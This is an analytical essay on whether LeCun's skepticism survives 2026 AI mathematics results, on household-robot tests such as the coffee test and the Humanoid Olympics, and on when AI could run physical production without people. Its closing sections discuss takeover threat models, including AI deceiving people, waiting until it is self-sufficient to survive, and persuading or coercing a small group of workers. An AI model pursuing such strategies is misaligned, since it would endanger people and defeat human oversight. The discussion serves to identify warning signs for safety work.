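The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute LeCun's argument, because he never said that AI would fail at mathematics. In the Zürich talk, which appeared online three months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, he listed proving theorems among the things that people find hard and computers do not. This is Moravec's paradox, and the results fit it well. In Seoul on October 12, about five weeks after the date Quanta Magazine gives for the Navier–Stokes announcement, LeCun repeated the comparison with a 10-year-old. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he contrasted AI's ability to prove theorems with robots' trouble with household tasks.

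But the results do make it harder to say that these systems cannot deal with anything new. In April, LeCun defined intelligence as "the ability to accomplish new tasks you've never been exposed to" and to solve new problems without prior training, and said language models lacked it. The Navier–Stokes problem had gone unsolved for about 90 years, so no training data contained the answer. The agents had a great deal of mathematical training, but so do mathematicians. By October, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun was saying that AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software, though those are large exceptions. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, recounts that on November 20 Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

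LeCun has offered two explanations for the exceptions. In Seoul he said that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, while the real world is much less predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). This is hard to accept for a proof that no human expert had managed to predict. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that a computer can check proofs and programs automatically, so a model can rate its own attempts. This explanation is much more convincing, but it separates tasks by how easily they can be checked rather than by whether they are physical. Legal argument, for example, is also hard to check, though it is not physical. If feedback is what separates mathematics from housework, the lack of household robots is evidence of a shortage of feedback more than of a special inability to understand the physical world.

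The mathematics also weakens one of LeCun's technical claims. He told Manyika that a language model that produces many candidate answers and picks the best is using a "very primitive form" of search, and that a machine should search among abstract representations instead of words. OpenAI's 10,000 agents presumably worked mostly in words, symbols and code, and that was enough to solve a Millennium Prize problem. A robot deciding how to grip a slippery bowl may still need the kind of search LeCun proposes, because words describe grips poorly.

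LeCun has not changed his conclusion. On November 30, 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him as saying that training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, this has little bearing on the AI systems now in robots, which learn from images, video and recorded movements as well as text. His own company, AMI Labs, does not reject those systems completely. In October, its researcher Quentin Garrido proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, using the first to predict the results of an action and the second to choose movements quickly (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*).

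The remaining disagreement is therefore about which kind of network will learn to handle the physical world, and how soon. In January 2025 LeCun said that robotics' equivalent of ChatGPT could be three to five years away, which would put it between 2028 and 2030. Stellar Moments suggests that his pessimism about current methods will have been wrong if robots that use vision-language-action models generalize in a meaningful way within two years of his Davos talk, which means by January 2028. A good test would be whether such a robot can by then clear a dinner table in a home it has never entered, with no training on that chore and no person controlling it.

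## Whether a capable household robot would be a sign of advanced AI

If a robot cleared a stranger's dinner table without training on that chore, many people would conclude that AI had become general. That conclusion would be sound only if a narrow system could not have done the same, and people have misjudged this before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do almost nothing except play chess.

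### Three tests that include physical work

The best-known physical test of AI began as a prediction by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", according to Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007). A participant in an AGI workshop at the University of Tennessee later turned the remark into a test, as Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting* recounts. The robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has no connection with the robot's developers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

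Foresight gives an economic reason to think that passing the coffee test requires general intelligence. Engineers could program most of the skills by hand, but building a coffee machine into the robot would be cheaper, so the only affordable way to pass would be to make a robot that could learn any similar chore. This argument was sensible when engineers had to write each skill themselves. Today a company can record people making coffee in a few dozen homes and train a network on the recordings, and it has a reason to do so because the test is famous.

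The abilities that AI lacks have also changed. When the workshop took place, AI could not hold a conversation on the doorstep or work out from a picture what an unfamiliar percolator was for. General models now do both well. A robot that passed the coffee test today would mostly show that someone had added good motor control to abilities that AI already had.

Robots have managed parts of the test. The encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* reports that Figure's first humanoid learned in January 2024 to operate a Keurig coffee machine from video demonstrations. Pressing the right buttons on a known machine is the easiest part of the test to train for.

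In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" that would compare artificial animals with living ones. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees. They assume that matching animals' perception and movement is most of the work of building general AI, and that reaching human-level intelligence from there would be a much smaller step.

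OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem before any robot could move through a tree like a squirrel, so AI did not have to match animals before it could do mathematics. But Zador and colleagues could be right that animal abilities are the larger part of the work. If so, a robot with a squirrel's agility would be a major advance even though it could not follow instructions.

The third test comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a forecasting question on the website Metaculus. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also be unified enough to, for example, describe its progress while it builds the car, so a company cannot pass with four unrelated programs. But the test uses one delicate assembly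 job to measure robotic ability in general, and a company could train a robot specifically to build model cars.

The system has to meet all four conditions, so the forecast date depends on whichever is met last. In June 2026 the Metaculus forecast was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. In October 2025 the forecast was October 2033 for Barnett's question and August 2027 for a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which does not require a robot. The robot requirement is probably one reason for the six-year gap, but the written tests differ too. The 2033 date for AGI therefore partly reflects when forecasters expect a robot to be able to assemble a model car.

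### The Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson's 15 household tests show how easily even an expert can misjudge what a task requires. When he published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in 2025, robots that learned from demonstrations had little feedback about force, no sense of touch and limited control of their fingers. Holson chose tasks that he thought would force engineers to invent new techniques. In one task, a person drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot must get the right key into a lock without putting the keys down. He thought robots were 3 to 10 years away from being able to hang up a dress shirt.

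Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the tasks within months, using cameras and simple grippers without force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that the robot spreading peanut butter judged how hard it was pressing by watching the knife bend and the bread squash. For each task, the engineers further trained the company's general model on hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks took less than nine hours of data. Holson had expected some tasks to require a sense of force, but more demonstrations were enough.

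The usual count of 11 tasks out of 15 is slightly high. Physical Intelligence lists ten. Its robot also peeled an orange, but the company does not count that because the robot used a metal tool and the rules forbid tools. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table. Holson still lists a one-handed version of that task as unclaimed, along with the orange, the dress shirt and one of the doors.

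Holson's rules also require only one uncut video of a success, so a medal shows that a robot can do a task but not how reliably. The robots' average success rate was 52%. At that rate, five attempts would produce at least one successful video 97% of the time. A robot with a 10% success rate would have a 90% chance of winning a medal within 22 attempts.

The result still differs from chess, because Physical Intelligence's robots depended on what their model had learned from other jobs, whereas Deep Blue's skill was no use for anything else. The company gave the same recordings to an ordinary vision-language model that had never learned to control a robot. That model completed none of the tasks and on average got 9% of the way through them, compared with 72% for the robot model. Training on pictures and text, plus a few hours of practice on the task, was not enough. The robots' success is therefore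 good evidence of a general ability to learn manipulation, but much weaker evidence of general intelligence, since nothing in the tests required the robot to work out for itself what to do.

Holson shortened the forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six because a demonstration of robots doing something useful in a human space came sooner than expected. That seems the right kind of conclusion, since the videos showed only that one stage had arrived early.

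Holson then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, part two. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Some need speed or strength that the first set did not. In one task, the robot helps a person carry a coffee table through a door, which the robot has to open while holding its end of the table. Commenters had complained that robots in cleaning videos waved the sponge around without cleaning much, so another task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. The hardest may be putting a cover on a duvet, for which the robot has 46 minutes, ten times as long as Holson took.

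These tasks should reveal more about robots' hands than the first set did. But Holson has again published the list in advance, so a company can record demonstrations of every task. itcanthink warns that a benchmark loses some of its value once it becomes widely accepted, because people start to cheat. This benchmark could lose value even without cheating, because the rules allow companies to train for each named task.

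### Which demonstrations would be informative

A robot's success at a task is strong evidence of generality only if a narrow robot would probably have failed. Five conditions make a narrow robot less likely to succeed, and the table applies them to the Olympic tasks.

| Condition | What else could explain a success without it | Physical Intelligence's Olympic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has never been in the home | It learned one room's layout and lighting | No test in unfamiliar homes reported |
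| It receives the chore only in words | Engineers trained it for that chore | Not met, because the engineers trained for each task |
| It gets few or no demonstrations | It copied its operators closely | Partly met, with under nine hours of data for most tasks |
| Nobody resets the scene | People cleared up its mistakes | No long run without resets reported |
| One system does many tasks | The company built a set of specialists | Partly met, with one general model but extra training for each task |

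The Olympic result partly meets two of the conditions but doesn't clearly meet any. An outsider chose the tasks, which is a strength that isn't in the table, since companies usually choose their own.

The requirement that the robot receive the chore only in words is probably the hardest to test fairly, because even the company may not know whether its recordings include a similar chore. The best protection is for someone else to choose the chore after the engineers have stopped changing the software. The coffee test would be much more informative if the householder replaced making coffee with a chore picked that morning.

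The robot should also meet all the conditions at once. Figure's Helix 2.5 worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, but Figure had trained a separate version for each chore. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 did a few short jobs that nobody had deliberately trained it for, but it needed coaching to use an air fryer. Together, these results do not show that one robot can do an unfamiliar chore in an unfamiliar home.

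Suppose an outsider took one robot to a new home, read it ten chores that the family had chosen that morning, and let it work through them with nobody tidying up in between. If it finished eight, that would be very strong evidence that its software could understand and plan physical work, because software hand-built for specific chores, or a network that had memorized a few, would almost certainly fail.

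The robot would not automatically qualify as AGI, because it might still be unable to draft a contract or learn accounting. As of December 2026, though, general models can already do a lot of desk work. If a company connected such a model to this robot and the combination kept both sets of abilities, one of the clearest remaining gaps between AI and people would have closed. We would learn very little about that gap from a robot that did only the family's laundry, even if it did it well.

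### Physical production without people

A capable household robot might also be a sign that AI could run physical production without people. This is a different milestone from general intelligence, because an AI could match people at every mental task and still need them to repair power stations and build chip factories.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, described this milestone as a "self-sufficient" AI population. If every person suddenly died, the AI systems and their machines could keep running and making copies of themselves. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and maintain the power supply. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

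Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how AI might get there. They expect AI to automate mental work first, because it has more data and avoids the delays of the physical world. Physical production would then grow in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they work. Better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce might together raise output about tenfold.
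2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots.
3. Very small machines, built with atomic precision, make almost anything that physics allows.

The second stage could grow quickly because robots can build more robots. The world's stock of robots last took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labor, it could double in roughly a year. Production would also get cheaper with experience, and they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

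Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. In just over five years, 20,000 robots would become about 10 million. The same growth would take nine years at a constant one-year doubling time, about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and about seven if it doubled after every five.

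These numbers depend on robots that can do every job in their own supply chain, including mining. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes such predictions for assuming that superintelligent AI could "solve robotics" without specifying what it would have to solve.

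The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes more specific objections in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. One reason is the slow growth of Starship, a company whose delivery robots carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. Six years ago, Lee expected these robots to be everywhere soon. They seemed to work well and needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not common, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profits.

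Lee also expects specialized machines to do most of a job and leave the rest to people. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there for the other 1%. If AI's supply chain now needs 30 million people, automating 99% of their work would still leave the equivalent of 300,000 essential workers, scattered across many sites. Some knowledge also exists only in workers' heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks.

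Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this hidden knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable AI could recover much of it by experimenting. That is plausible for a chip factory, where automation would be very profitable, but less convincing for thousands of obscure suppliers, which have less to gain from automating their last few jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs, so the forecast depends heavily on robots that could pass the ten-chore test.

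The two sides disagree less about manufacturing than their dates suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Doubling every year from 20,000 robots would produce 100 million in about 12 years, which is within Lee's range. They disagree more about when a good enough prototype will exist and whether growth will then accelerate. Cotra thinks software is the main limit on today's humanoids, while Lee thinks their hands, energy use and durability are far from good enough. In Renault's trials, robot hands broke within days, which supports Lee on durability.

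### Household robots as a warning sign

AI could become dangerous before household robots become capable, because it doesn't need a body to break into computer systems or deceive people. Anthropic's researchers saw AI take over most of the work in cybersecurity before they saw signs of the same pattern in robotics. A government that waited for capable robots before acting could miss years of warning signs in software.

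AI could also gain control over the physical world without robots. In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages, AI gains influence over production by telling people what to do. Lee, who is skeptical about robots, accepts that AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people would refuse. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world while it still depended on people for important physical tasks, and that nobody should delay safety measures until AI is self-sufficient.

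Self-sufficiency matters more for the risk of extinction. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power stations would soon lose power and shut down. This dependence gives an AI trying to survive a reason to wait, but it doesn't protect against an AI that misjudges how dependent it is, or against people who use AI to build a weapon.

Household robots could also be mistaken for a sign of advanced AI. A durable hand with good touch sensors, or a few hundred million more hours of recordings, might make laundry robots common without making AI any better at planning or research. Newspapers would probably still report that AI had become general. The robots would be an important product, but they would not by themselves be a reason to expect AI to start running factories or outsmarting governments.

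Someone looking for warning signs would do better to measure each danger separately, for example by testing whether AI can hack. To measure AI's self-sufficiency, Cotra would like researchers to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it could not run without. Cotra guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to thousands, an AI might need to persuade or coerce only a small group.

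Lee would watch humanoids in particular and calls them "a canary in the coal mine". If their numbers stay low while specialized robots spread, people are probably still doing the awkward last 1% of the work. Much of that work resembles housework, because it is varied, hard to plan and done in places built for human bodies. A household robot that passed the ten-chore test would therefore be a warning that machines might soon manage the last 1%, though it would not show that they were cheap, durable or numerous enough to do so.

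Signs of advanced AI may also appear in factories before they appear in homes. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the first autonomous robots may specialize in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable. Robots in factories also avoid many of the safety and repair problems they face in homes. The earliest clear sign of self-sufficiency might therefore be a robot factory and its suppliers that keep increasing their output while employing fewer and fewer people.
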